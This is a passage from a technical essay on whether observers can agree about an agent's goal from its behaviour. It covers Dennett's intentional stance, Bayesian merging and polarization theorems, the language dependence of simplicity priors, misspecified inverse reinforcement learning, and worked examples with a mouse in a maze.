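Tests of internal states avoid some of these problems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), for example, describes a method based on the internal workings of a policy. Rajcic and Søgaard raise two objections to such methods. First, different systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, so a test that works on one may fail on another. Second, a goal can depend on things outside the agent. A mouse may have learned to find cheese while representing it only as something yellow, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus even if she doesn't know it.

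Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, though they concede that the program may be at fault. That explanation seems at least as likely. The weights determine everything a network does, so an experimenter could run each network on examples of both tasks and see which task it did well. This test would fail only if the networks trained on one task were also good at the other.

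Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, and they say that a measurement shows how well a particular formal model fits a system. But that fit is itself a fact, since two observers who apply the same model to the same behavior must get the same result. Their argument therefore counts against a measure that is independent of any model, but it is compatible with Dennett's claim that the success of an interpretation is objective.

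### Unseen differences and no differences

An experimenter could answer many of the questions Rajcic and Søgaard raise about granularity. She could replace the cheese with cream cheese, or offer the mouse cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. The mouse's policy includes what it would do in these tests, even if no one runs them.

The same is true of Ann and Bob's original disagreement, even if the cheese never leaves the corner. The mouse is already disposed to go one way or the other if somebody moves the cheese, just as a match is disposed to light even if nobody strikes it. So one of the observers is making the better prediction about a situation that may never arise. Someone who calls both attributions correct because they have matched the record so far is overlooking a fact about the mouse.

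In the example of Ella, Brown and Jones disagree about what she will do, and one of them is wrong about that. Dennett claims only that no further fact makes one imperfect summary of her behavior the true account of her mind.

The claim is more plausible when two attributions agree in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann supply the clearest case. For any planner $p$, they define a negated planner $-p$ that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Negating the reward as well cancels the change:

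$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

The competent and reversed explanations of the corner-seeking mouse are related in this way, so Ann and Bob could know everything about its behavior and still disagree about which is true.

Such cases are common. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) assume that an observer knows a system's whole policy and look for every combination of goal and beliefs that would make the policy optimal. They prove that at least one combination exists for every system, and in general there are many, some of very different character. For any system that behaves deterministically, one combination makes its actual behavior the only optimal behavior, because the system is taken to believe that doing anything else would end all chance of success.

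McGregor and colleagues see this multiplicity as a strength of their approach because it reflects the observer's freedom to choose an interpretation. They also acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet identify which interpretations are more natural or useful. Dennett chooses between interpretations by first assuming perfect rationality and revising that assumption only when the circumstances require it. This favors saying that the mouse wants the corner over saying that it wants to avoid the corner and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann would call his starting point a normative assumption. For Dennett, it is part of the method that gives talk of goals its meaning, so he doesn't need a separate fact to justify it.

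Without such a rule, the claim that both attributions are correct gives no guidance to anyone who wants to help the mouse. Dennett agrees that people interpret one another for more than prediction, but he argues that the other uses depend on interpretation's predictive power. Both attributions have the same predictive power, so a helper needs something more.

### What the mechanism could add

Realists about goals reply that behavior is only evidence of something inside the agent. They compare having a belief or desire to having a virus. Other people can make good guesses from the symptoms, but whether someone has the virus depends on their internal state. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a strong version of this view, on which beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behavior also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel's 2011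 estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably hold some form of representationalism, a realist theory of this general kind on which believing something means having an internal representation of it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes psychosemantics, a research program that aims in part to state the physical conditions under which a system has a given belief or desire.

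If realists are right, two mice with the same policy could have different goals. One mouse's brain might assign the corner a high number and choose the route with the highest total, while the other's assigns it a low number and chooses the route with the lowest total. An observer who could read these numbers could tell the mice apart.

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) answers that an internal representation is another text that needs interpreting. Examining it sometimes helps settle what a person meant. Dennett imagines a man who scribbles "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" just before falling into a coma, and a study of his brain shows that he was writing in French about a large legacy of sixteen bears. In other cases, the internal evidence is as ambiguous as the behavior. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and signaled "out" with his thumb while shouting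 "safe", and he could not say which he had meant. A brain scan might have found both intentions.

This answer handles the case of the two mice well. A low number has no meaning by itself. In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that an internal state can represent something only because of its role in regulating behavior. If a mouse always chooses the route with the lowest total, the numbers function as penalties, and a mouse that minimizes the penalty for getting to the corner wants to get there. Navigation software also minimizes distance, and we don't infer from this that it dislikes its destinations. The two brains do differ, but the difference seems to be one of notation.

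The answer is weaker when the mechanisms differ in more than their signs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as beliefs should when new information arrives, and whether its acts are optimal given those beliefs and a stated goal. This can rule out interpretations that fit the behavior but not the mechanism. But McGregor and colleagues note that more than one interpretation can pass an earlier test of this kind. Researchers have begun to look for such structure in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues decoded a rough map and short plans from a model navigating a grid, but altering its internal states did not reliably change its moves.

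Dennett accepts that internal structure can narrow the choice of interpretation. A simple thermostat's state could stand for the temperature of a room, the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what an engineer connects it to. If she adds a camera, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, far fewer interpretations of that state remain workable. Eventually only one is practical, although Dennett insists that it is never the only possible one. The numbers in a real mouse's brain would presumably also affect what it learns, what it remembers and when it feels safe, so anyone reading them backward would have to reinterpret all those processes too. Dennett and a realist would probably attribute the same goal to such an animal but disagree about whether anything beyond these connections makes the attribution true.

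## Whether the observers share the same possibilities and the same model of rationality

Ann and Bob have mostly disagreed only about how probable each goal is. They have agreed on which records of behavior are possible, and they have assumed the same planner, so they expect the same moves from an agent with a given goal. Merging depends on their agreement about which records are possible, and without a shared planner it reveals little about goals. Two real observers of the same agent could easily disagree about either.

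### Ruling out different things

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes absolute continuity, which here means that Bob gives no positive probability to anything that Ann rules out. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that this condition is also essentially necessary. If Ann gives some probability to every finite record, and Bob expects her forecasts to merge with his, then his probabilities must be absolutely continuous with respect to hers. (Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference also allow opinions that are not countably additive, and for some of these the condition isn't even sufficient. Two such opinions can agree about every finite record and disagree about the infinite future, so no data ever favors one over the other. Simplicity priors don't have this problem.)

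Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, worked out what an observer must expect when the condition fails. They write Ann's probabilities $P$ as a mixture:

$$P = \delta P^a + (1-\delta) P^s$$

The part $P^a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to Bob's probabilities $Q$. The part $P^s$ gives probability 1 to some event to which Bob gives probability 0. Nielsen and Stewart assume that Bob gives positive probability to every finite record that Ann considers possible, so he can always update on what he and Ann see. They prove that Ann must then give probability $\delta$ to merging and probability $1-\delta$ to polarization, in which the distance $d_n$ between their forecasts rises to its maximum of 1. She must therefore give probability 0 to the distance settling at a value such as 0.6 or going up and down forever.

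The proof treats Ann's opinion as a biased coin toss between two distributions, $P^a$ and $P^s$. With probability $\delta$ the record comes from $P^a$, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Otherwise the record comes from $P^s$, and Ann becomes sure of an event that Bob ruled out at the start. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so Bob continues to rule that event out.

Suppose Bob considers only the two mice described so far, which err at a tenth of all forks. Ann gives a 5% probability to a third mouse, which wants the corner and never errs. Bob gives positive probability to any finite run of corner turns, but probability zero to a run that never ends. Ann therefore gives probability 0.95 to merging with Bob and 0.05 to polarizing. If the mouse turns toward the corner forever, Ann becomes sure that it will never err, Bob remains sure that it will, and $d_n$ goes to 1. Yet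 both conclude that the mouse wants the corner, and their forecasts for the next fork differ by only ten percentage points. Polarization in this sense can be harmless to someone who only wants to know the goal. It is more serious when an observer has not considered the agent's actual goal, as when someone watching the CoinRun agent never considered "keep moving right".

Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. Every observer has to give most infinite records probability zero, and no principle determines whose zeros should be the standard. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreement about what to rule out may help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make the agreement true by definition, without giving evidence that actual researchers agree. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* likewise calls for substantive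 restrictions on beliefs beyond what rationality requires, ideally based on experiments on human behavior.

### Simplicity priors that a computer can run

Observers with full simplicity priors satisfy the condition automatically, because every program in one universal language has a translation in every other. But Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that nobody can use such a prior. Calculating it would require finding the shortest program for any record, and no algorithm can do that. Defenders of simplicity priors answer that an observer can approximate the ideal, for instance by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. Neth replies that this undercuts the appeal to convergence, because two computable approximations need not converge.

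The reason is an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Take any computable rule $p$ for forecasting the mouse's turns, and write 1 for a turn toward the corner and 0 for a turn toward the cheese. Choose the first turn $D_1$ arbitrarily, and then have the mouse defy the forecast every time:

$$D_{n+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(1 \mid D_1,\dots,D_n) < \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

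The sequence $D$ is computable, since a program can run the rule and output the opposite. But $p$ gives each turn after the first a probability of at most one half, given the turns before it. It therefore gives the first $n$ turns a probability of at most $2^{-(n-1)}$, and the whole sequence a probability of zero. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

A prior can fail to predict a very simple sequence. An observer who treats each turn as a fair coin toss never learns to predict a mouse that always turns toward the cheese. Ann's two-goal prior fails on a different sequence. She starts out expecting the cheese, so in this sequence the mouse first turns toward the corner four times, until she favors the corner by about 6 to 1. It then turns toward the cheese, which makes her narrowly favor the cheese again, and from then on it alternates. Ann never gives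 the turn the mouse makes next a probability above one half, although an observer who had considered alternation would soon predict every turn.

A computable prior must rule out its own diagonal sequence, but it can give positive probability to a sequence that another prior rules out. An observer whose prior does this must, by Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, give some probability to polarization. Neth notes that two approximations may differ because the observers began with different languages or approximated the same ideal prior in different ways. Requiring all observers to assign probability zero to the same events would restore merging. But it would also make everyone rule out some computable sequence, and the ideal prior was attractive because it ruled out none.

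Neth doubts that any physical observer, human or artificial, could have uncomputable probabilities. This doubt counts against a possible objection that an observer's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them.

The dilemma removes a guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't show that observers usually diverge. If two observers share a planner and a finite list of goals, their opinions will merge whatever positive weights they give the goals, and a computer can calculate both priors. Disagreement can persist when each observer draws up a list in a different language. If Ann considers every goal with a description under 300 bits in her language, and Bob does the same in his, some goals may appear on only one list. If the agent has one of those goals, and its behavior distinguishes that goal from everything on the other list, only the observer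 whose list includes the goal will find it.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proposes spreading an observer's probability over all universal machines instead of choosing one. A hyperprior $\mathcal{H}$ gives each machine $U_i$ a weight, and the probability of a record $x$ is

$$P_{\mathcal{H}}(x) = \sum_i \mathcal{H}(U_i)\, P_{U_i}(x)$$

where $P_{U_i}$ is the simplicity prior for machine $U_i$. If Ann gave her own language a weight of 0.9 and Bob's a weight of 0.1, her initial odds for the cheese would be about 9 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. She could also learn which language to use from the records of other agents, because each record shifts weight toward the machines that made it more probable. If the machine that generates the records has weight $w$ in her hyperprior, her total extra surprise stays below $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however many records she sees.

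Young also proves that these mixtures are the same class of priors as the simplicity priors, so any mixture over languages is equivalent to the simplicity prior for some single language. The observer still has to choose the hyperprior. The method is as uncomputable as the original, so it doesn't escape Neth's dilemma.

### Reading the same act in opposite ways

Observers who consider the same goals may still disagree about what each goal would lead the agent to do. Suppose Ann and Bob settle their dispute about languages and both start at even odds between the cheese and the corner. Ann assumes, as before, that the mouse takes the branch toward its goal at nine forks in ten. Bob believes that the mouse systematically errs, taking the branch away from its goal at nine forks in ten.

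Each turn toward the corner now adds 3.17 bits to Ann's log odds for the corner and subtracts 3.17 bits from Bob's. After seven average forks, Ann gives odds of about 220,000 to 1 that the mouse wants the corner, and Bob gives the same odds that it wants the cheese. Their forecasts are identical throughout. Ann expects the mouse to keep heading for the corner because she thinks it wants to be there, and Bob expects the same because he thinks it wants the cheese and will keep going the wrong way. With their original priors, Ann would switch to favoring the corner by 215 to 1, and Bob would switch to favoring the cheese by the same odds.

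Nielsen and Stewart give the general condition for this kind of divergence. If Bob's initial probability for a hypothesis $h$ is no higher than Ann's, evidence $E$ lowers his and raises hers exactly when

$$\frac{P_{\text{Bob}}(E \mid h)}{P_{\text{Bob}}(E \mid \text{not } h)} < 1 < \frac{P_{\text{Ann}}(E \mid h)}{P_{\text{Ann}}(E \mid \text{not } h)}$$

For a turn toward the corner, Bob's ratio is 1/9 and Ann's is 9, though both follow Bayes' rule. In a 1979 experiment, people who read the same conflicting studies of the death penalty became more convinced of what they already believed. Nielsen and Stewart show that such divergence alone does not establish irrationality, though some psychologists took it as clear evidence. Seeing more forks would not bring Ann and Bob to agree either, because Bob's planner is the negation of Ann's in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, meaning that it does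 for any goal what Ann's would do for the opposite goal.

### Doubts about the planner

The same thing can happen when neither observer is certain of a planner. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, studies observers who agree on how probable the evidence is in every possible state of the world but have to answer more than one question about that state. The paper's main example is about economic and immigration policy, but the same numbers can be applied to the mouse's goal and competence. An "able" mouse takes the branch toward its goal nine times in ten, and a "contrary" mouse takes the other branch nine times in ten. The table shows what Ann and Bob believe before and after a very long record in which the mouse turns toward the corner 90% of the time.

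| | Ann, before | Ann, after | Bob, before | Bob, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, wants the corner | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Contrary, wants the corner | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Able, wants the cheese | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Contrary, wants the cheese | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Wants the corner, in total | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Able, in total | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Ann and Bob start 25 percentage points apart on each question and end 50 points apart. If the mouse had turned toward the cheese 90% of the time, the only possibilities left would have been the two they agreed about, and both would have given each answer a probability of one half.

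Danenberg proves that when there are two questions with two answers each, essentially only one kind of evidence can leave the observers further apart on both questions. That evidence has to link the answers to the two questions, as the record in the table links "able" with "corner" and "contrary" with "cheese", without showing which pair is right. No single piece of evidence can push the observers apart by a stricter standard, which compares their whole distributions instead of one question at a time. In the table, Ann's odds between the two surviving possibilities are 3 to 1 both before and after the record, and Bob's are 1 to 3. The record eliminates the mixed possibilities that had kept their answers closer together.

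Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz found that even a tiny doubt about how to interpret evidence can prevent agreement (*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, 2016). In their example, adapted to the mouse, Ann is 99% sure that the mouse turns toward its goal at 89% to 91% of forks, while Bob is 99% sure that the figure is 79% to 81%. Each gives a 1% chance that the turns have nothing to do with the goal, in which case every long-run frequency is equally likely.

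Suppose the mouse turns toward the corner at 80% of forks forever. Bob would expect this of a mouse that wants the corner, so his odds for the corner rise by a factor of nearly 5,000. Ann expected a figure near 90% or near 10%, so she concludes that the turns are uninformative and goes back to her original odds of 1,024 to 1 for the cheese. Both expect the mouse to turn toward the corner at 80% of future forks, so their forecasts have merged. If the figure had been 90%, Bob would have gone back to his original odds. Ann would have changed her mind, but even an infinite record would have left her at only about 5 to 1 for the corner.

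Before seeing any behavior, each observer is almost sure of learning the goal from the record and almost sure that the other will learn nothing. In the original example, observers who start with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 stay at least 1/3 apart even as the doubt shrinks toward zero.

Complete certainty about the planner would avoid the problem. An observer who was certain of the 90% figure would treat the 80% record as bad luck, however long it lasted, and would gain about 1.9 bits of evidence for the corner at each fork. Acemoglu and colleagues consider such certainty unreasonable. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country might look like proof of a secret weapons program, but residue everywhere would suggest faulty measurements.

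Whether agreement survives a small doubt depends partly on how the observers distribute that doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues show, for a standard class of examples, that agreement breaks down if the distribution has thick tails, like the Pareto distribution, but not if it has thin ones, like the normal distribution. They also prove that when the doubt is small enough, the observers' beliefs stay very close for a long period before they separate. Real observers see only finite records, so they might never reach the point where their beliefs separate.

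### When every planner on the list is wrong

Ann and Bob might also share a planner that is false. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that a wrong model eventually restricts an observer to a set of hypotheses that may contain more than one member, and that her probabilities within this set need not settle down. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much richer models. In their theorem, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities $p_0$. For a goal $g$ and turns $a$, this is

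$$D(p_0 \,\|\, p_g) = \sum_a p_0(a) \log_2 \frac{p_0(a)}{p_g(a)}$$

The divergence is the average extra surprise per turn, in bits, for an observer who predicts with $g$ instead of the true probabilities. If the mouse turns toward the corner at 60% of forks, the divergence is 0.45 bits for the corner and 1.08 bits for the cheese, so Ann and Bob both become certain that it wants the corner. They are right if the mouse wants the corner and is clumsier than they assumed, but wrong if it wants the cheese and often avoids the brightly lit branch that leads there.

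If the mouse turns at random, taking each branch half the time, the two hypotheses fit its behavior equally well on average. Ann's and Bob's log odds then wander up and down together without limit, and each observer is nearly certain of the cheese at some times and of the corner at others. But after 10,000 forks, the chance that they favor different goals is only about 2%. Two observers can therefore confidently agree on a goal even when the mouse is moving at random.

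Other errors in the planner distort the inferred reward even when the agent's behavior is informative. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the planner can lead to very large errors in the reward. Besides the discount factor, it identifies the transition function, the observer's model of where each act leads, as a particular weakness. Potential shaping explains this case too, because the shaping terms cancel only if the observer has the right next-state probabilities. In the worst case, Ann and Bob could infer very different rewards because they disagree slightly about how often a door in the maze sticks.

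An observer can also be wrong about the agent's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who effectively can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly toward the opposite reward, much as Bob does. Some mistakes about the options do far less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure what the options are may be able to choose an assumption that risks only the less harmful mistakes.

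Hong and Bhatia proved that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner. They also tested their conclusions in control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the bound uses the ordinary geometric distance between reward functions, which can be small even when the functions are very dissimilar. They add that the bound assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Several of the results also need strong log-concavity, a technical condition that, they note, may not hold in typical problems. These objections limit where the bound applies but don't refute it. Where it fails, Ann and Bob could agree almost exactly about how the mouse plans and still infer very different rewards.

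## How much behavior is needed before the observers agree

The merging theorems guarantee that two observers who share a list of goals and a planner will eventually agree, but they don't specify when. For a pair of goals, a short calculation does, using how far the true goal starts behind the other and how quickly evidence for it arrives.

### The waiting time

Suppose the true goal starts $G$ bits behind its rival in an observer's log odds, and she wants to end up $C$ bits in favor of it. Each distinguishing situation adds $D$ bits on average, and a fraction $f$ of episodes contain one. After $n$ episodes her expected log odds are $-G + nfD$. Setting this equal to $C$ gives the waiting time:

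$$n = \frac{G + C}{f\,D}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rival goal's predictions from those of the true goal.

Ann starts 10 bits behind, and reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes another 6.6 bits. Each fork gives her 2.54 bits on average, so she needs to see about seven forks. If only one maze in a thousand contains a fork, she needs to see about 7,000 mazes.

Suppose "corner" is 200 bits longer than "cheese" in Ann's language. Her initial odds against the corner are then about 1.6 × 10^60 to 1. She still needs only about 82 forks, or 82,000 mazes, because the number of forks needed grows with the logarithm of her prior odds. The best argument for the view that priors hardly matter is that a few dozen informative acts can overcome even a prior this strong.

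The information rate can matter more than the prior. If the mouse took the branch toward its goal at only 60% of forks, and Ann knew this, each fork would give her 0.117 bits of evidence on average. She would need about 142 forks to overcome the original 10-bit gap, which is more than she needs to overcome a 200-bit gap with the more competent mouse. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) similarly finds that, in groups whose members also learn from one another's opinions, a member's belief in a false state falls faster the better she can distinguish it from the true one. Nobody in the group can learn faster than a hypothetical member who always has the most informative signal.

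These waiting times are averages. Ann needs twelve forks, not seven, to pass 99 to 1 in 97% of runs. The number of forks also varies, and in about 45% of records that contain 7,000 mazes, the mouse meets fewer than seven forks.

Agreement comes more slowly when the possibilities form a continuum, as they would if the mouse could value the cheese and the corner in any proportion. *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures* (2023) studies observers who start with a guess about a whole distribution and some confidence in that guess. If both have the same confidence $\alpha$, one component of their disagreement shrinks in proportion to $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ after $n$ observations. Reducing it to a hundredth takes $99\alpha$ observations, and reducing it to a thousandth takes about ten times as many. With only two goals, each further tenfold reduction takes Ann little more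 than one fork. Observers who start with the same guess but different confidence can move apart at first, because one revises the guess faster than the other.

### Green, grue and the size of the gap

The formula is useful only to someone who knows $G$. For two simplicity priors, $G$ depends on the reference languages and has no general upper limit. For example, suppose we change any universal language so that the one-bit program 0 describes the corner goal and every other program must begin with a 1 followed by 200 zeros. The new language can still express everything the old one could, but its shortest description of the cheese goal is at least 200 bits longer than its shortest description of the corner goal. Requiring more zeros can make this difference arbitrarily large.

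This does not contradict the invariance theorem, which limits the difference between two languages' description lengths by a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that for two fixed languages, this difference becomes negligible per symbol as a sequence grows, but once a sequence is fixed, someone can still pick two languages whose description lengths for it differ by any amount.

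People who speak a rigged language may not notice that it is rigged. Neth illustrates this with a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one. English speakers find "green" simpler because defining "grue" requires mentioning observation. For someone whose basic vocabulary included "grue" instead, "green" would need the longer definition. Neth concludes that a simplicity prior gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green unless there is a principled reason to prefer one language to the other.

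Goals have the same problem. A mouse might want the corner in its first thousand mazes and the cheese in all later ones. During the first thousand mazes, it would act just as it would if it always wanted the corner, so $D$ is zero and the observer can't tell the two goals apart. After that, the observer can test this goal, but can't yet rule out similar goals that switch later.

But she can't be wrong about such changes indefinitely. Suppose "all emeralds are green" is true and takes 200 bits to state in her language. Her total extra surprise then can't exceed 200 bits. Each time she is 99% sure that the next emerald will be blue and it turns out green, she adds 6.6 bits to that total, so she can make this mistake at most 30 times. The limit doesn't determine when the mistakes will come, and a longer description would allow more of them.

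### Whether some languages are better than others

The amount of behavior observers need to see before they agree depends on the choice of language, or universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says that algorithmic information theory usually treats this choice as largely insignificant because the field's theorems hold for every universal machine. But a theorem that holds for every machine cannot contain a number that varies with the machine, so these theorems cannot specify how much behavior is needed.

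Attempts to single out a natural machine have failed. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) discusses one by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with the probability of each move depending on how long a program one machine needs to simulate the other. Stable long-run frequencies would have given each machine an impartial weight, but the process has no stable distribution.

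Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, examined whether a stricter definition could narrow the choice of language. Kolmogorov's definition requires only that a language's shortest descriptions never exceed those of any other language by more than a constant. Solomonoff's also requires that the language can run any other language's programs once they are given a suitable prefix. For the basic version of complexity, they proved that any set of description lengths allowed by Kolmogorov's definition is also allowed by Solomonoff's. Programs that begin with a long enough run of zeros are never the shortest description of anything, so a designer can replace them with a universal language without changing the length of any shortest description.

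There are only estimates of how far reasonable languages differ. In 1965 Kolmogorov guessed hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, thought a careful construction might reduce the figure to tens of bits. He wanted it that low because complexity often appears as an exponent, as it does in a simplicity prior. John Tromp later wrote a universal program in 425 bits of combinatory logic, a minimal programming language. Bauwens and colleagues expect a larger difference between ordinary languages. They recall that an interpreter for a language such as Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes, which suggests 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

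The table shows what gaps of these sizes would mean for an observer of the mouse who wants odds of 99 to 1.

| Prior disadvantage of the true goal | Forks needed | Mazes needed, at one fork per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 7,000 |
| 200 bits | 82 | 82,000 |
| 10,000 bits | about 3,900 | about 3.9 million |
| 100,000 bits | about 39,000 | about 39 million |

The last two rows are worst cases, because the length of an interpreter sets only an upper limit on how far two languages can disagree. They may disagree much less about any particular pair of goals. For example, two languages may both have short words for cheese and corners even if translating between them takes a long interpreter.

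### Starting with background knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the choice of machine matters for short records, but they argue that real observers never start with a short record, because they have a lifetime of observations and can draw on everything science has established. An observer can use this knowledge $y$ in two ways. She can place it before the new record, or she can measure the length of each hypothesis's description given $y$, written $K(h \mid y)$. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory, and argue that with enough background knowledge the choice of machine hardly affects the predictions.

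They support this with a limit on future errors. If $x$ is a record of $n$ observations and $\mu$ is the process that generates it, then

$$\sum_{t>n} \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid x] \le \big(K(\mu \mid x) + K(n)\big) \ln 2 + c$$

where $h_t$ measures the distance between the observer's forecast and the true probabilities at step $t$. Suppose the process shows the same picture over and over, and the picture takes a million bits to describe. Before the first showing, the limit on total error is around a million. After one showing, the rest of the process has a very short description, "the same again", and the limit becomes very small.

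If Ann and Bob have already studied many mice of the same kind, their opinions about this one may start much closer together, and they may need to see less of its behavior before they agree. Their background knowledge has to bear on the choice between the two goals. Facts about astronomy would leave the descriptions of "cheese" and "corner" about as long as before. The constant $c$ also still depends on the reference language, so the reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

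Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the newest version of this reply in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They concede that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, since one can always design a code that gives the shortest words to whatever the prior favors. They therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, measured by the length of the shortest program that can produce something from all the information the observer already has (her "vantage point"). They prove that, up to a constant, a rival method can predict better than this observer only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that she lacks.

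A shared library could greatly reduce the gap between Ann's and Bob's languages if it contains interpreters for both. Instead of writing out a 10,000-bit interpreter, each can give its address, which takes about 20 bits in a library of a million items. Their log odds for any two goals could then differ by at most about 40 bits, apart from small constants. If Bob started undecided, Ann would need at most 19 forks to reach 99 to 1.

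The savings depend on how the library is arranged. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. That library would be useless to an observer because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself.

They also argue that experience cannot justify the initial bias. Suppose a function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and an observer has seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, that it returns every number unchanged, fits all three cases. So does the rule $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, with remainders taken after division by 19, but this rule maps 0 to 9. Of the functions that fit, exactly as many map 0 to 9 as map it to 0. Learning about other functions first helps only if the observer already assumes that the next function will resemble them.

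The reply is therefore strongest for observers who already share most of their information and vocabulary, such as two people from the same scientific community. It is weaker for observers with different vantage points, because each can do well by the standard of her own information and still start far from the other.

### Evidence from single journeys

Orseau and colleagues give scores for short records in their comparison of agents and devices. They moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. One account is that the triangle is an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The other is that it is a device whose next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. Each account is scored by its surprise, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole journey,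 measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The table adds the odds for an observer who starts undecided and for one who starts at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a device.

| Journey | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent | Final odds from an even start | Final odds from 1,000 to 1 for a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent | Almost even |
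| To the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent | 98 to 1 for an agent |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for a device | Over 250 billion to 1 for a device |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device | 12,000 to 1 for a device |

On the straight run, the behavior favors the agent account by 6.85 nats. This is nearly conclusive for an observer who started undecided, but it only brings the skeptic to about even odds. The published probability of 1.00 for "agent" assumes even prior odds, so it depends on that choice as well as on the behavior.

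The scores also show that a record's length is a poor guide to how much evidence it contains. A hundred random steps produced about 2.5 nats, while 25 steps in a circle produced more than 19. The slow route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet it was better evidence of a goal than the direct run. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon outweighed the detours. A simple set of reactions could explain a direct run fairly well, but not a long journey through a difficult part of the grid.

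The result for the straight run also depends on the list of goals being short. The agent account spreads its prior evenly over four balloons, which carries a penalty of 1.4 nats. With a million equally probable goals, only one of which fitted the run, the penalty would be 13.8 nats, and the same run would favor a device by about 265 to 1.

### When the record is short

An observer with a deadline can turn the waiting-time formula around. On average, a record of $n$ episodes can overcome a prior disadvantage of at most

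$$G_{\max} = nfD - C$$

With one fork per thousand mazes, a record of 100,000 mazes is enough to bring an observer to 99 to 1 for the corner even if she starts with a gap of about 247 bits to overcome. For a record of 1,000 mazes, the gap that can be overcome is negative, at about −4.1 bits, which means that on average the record brings her to 99 to 1 only if she already favored the corner by at least 17 to 1.

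Neth points out that, in general, convergence in the long run does not resolve worries about subjectivity in the short run. The theorem holds equally for observers who will agree after seven forks and for observers who need 39,000. To tell which case she is in, an observer needs figures for both the prior gap and the information rate. Ann has them because both goals have known descriptions and she has assumed a definite error rate for the mouse. With a less familiar agent, she would first have to think of the rival goal. Until she did, she couldn't tell which situations distinguish it from the goal she has in mind, or how often they arise.

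## Rare acts with high stakes

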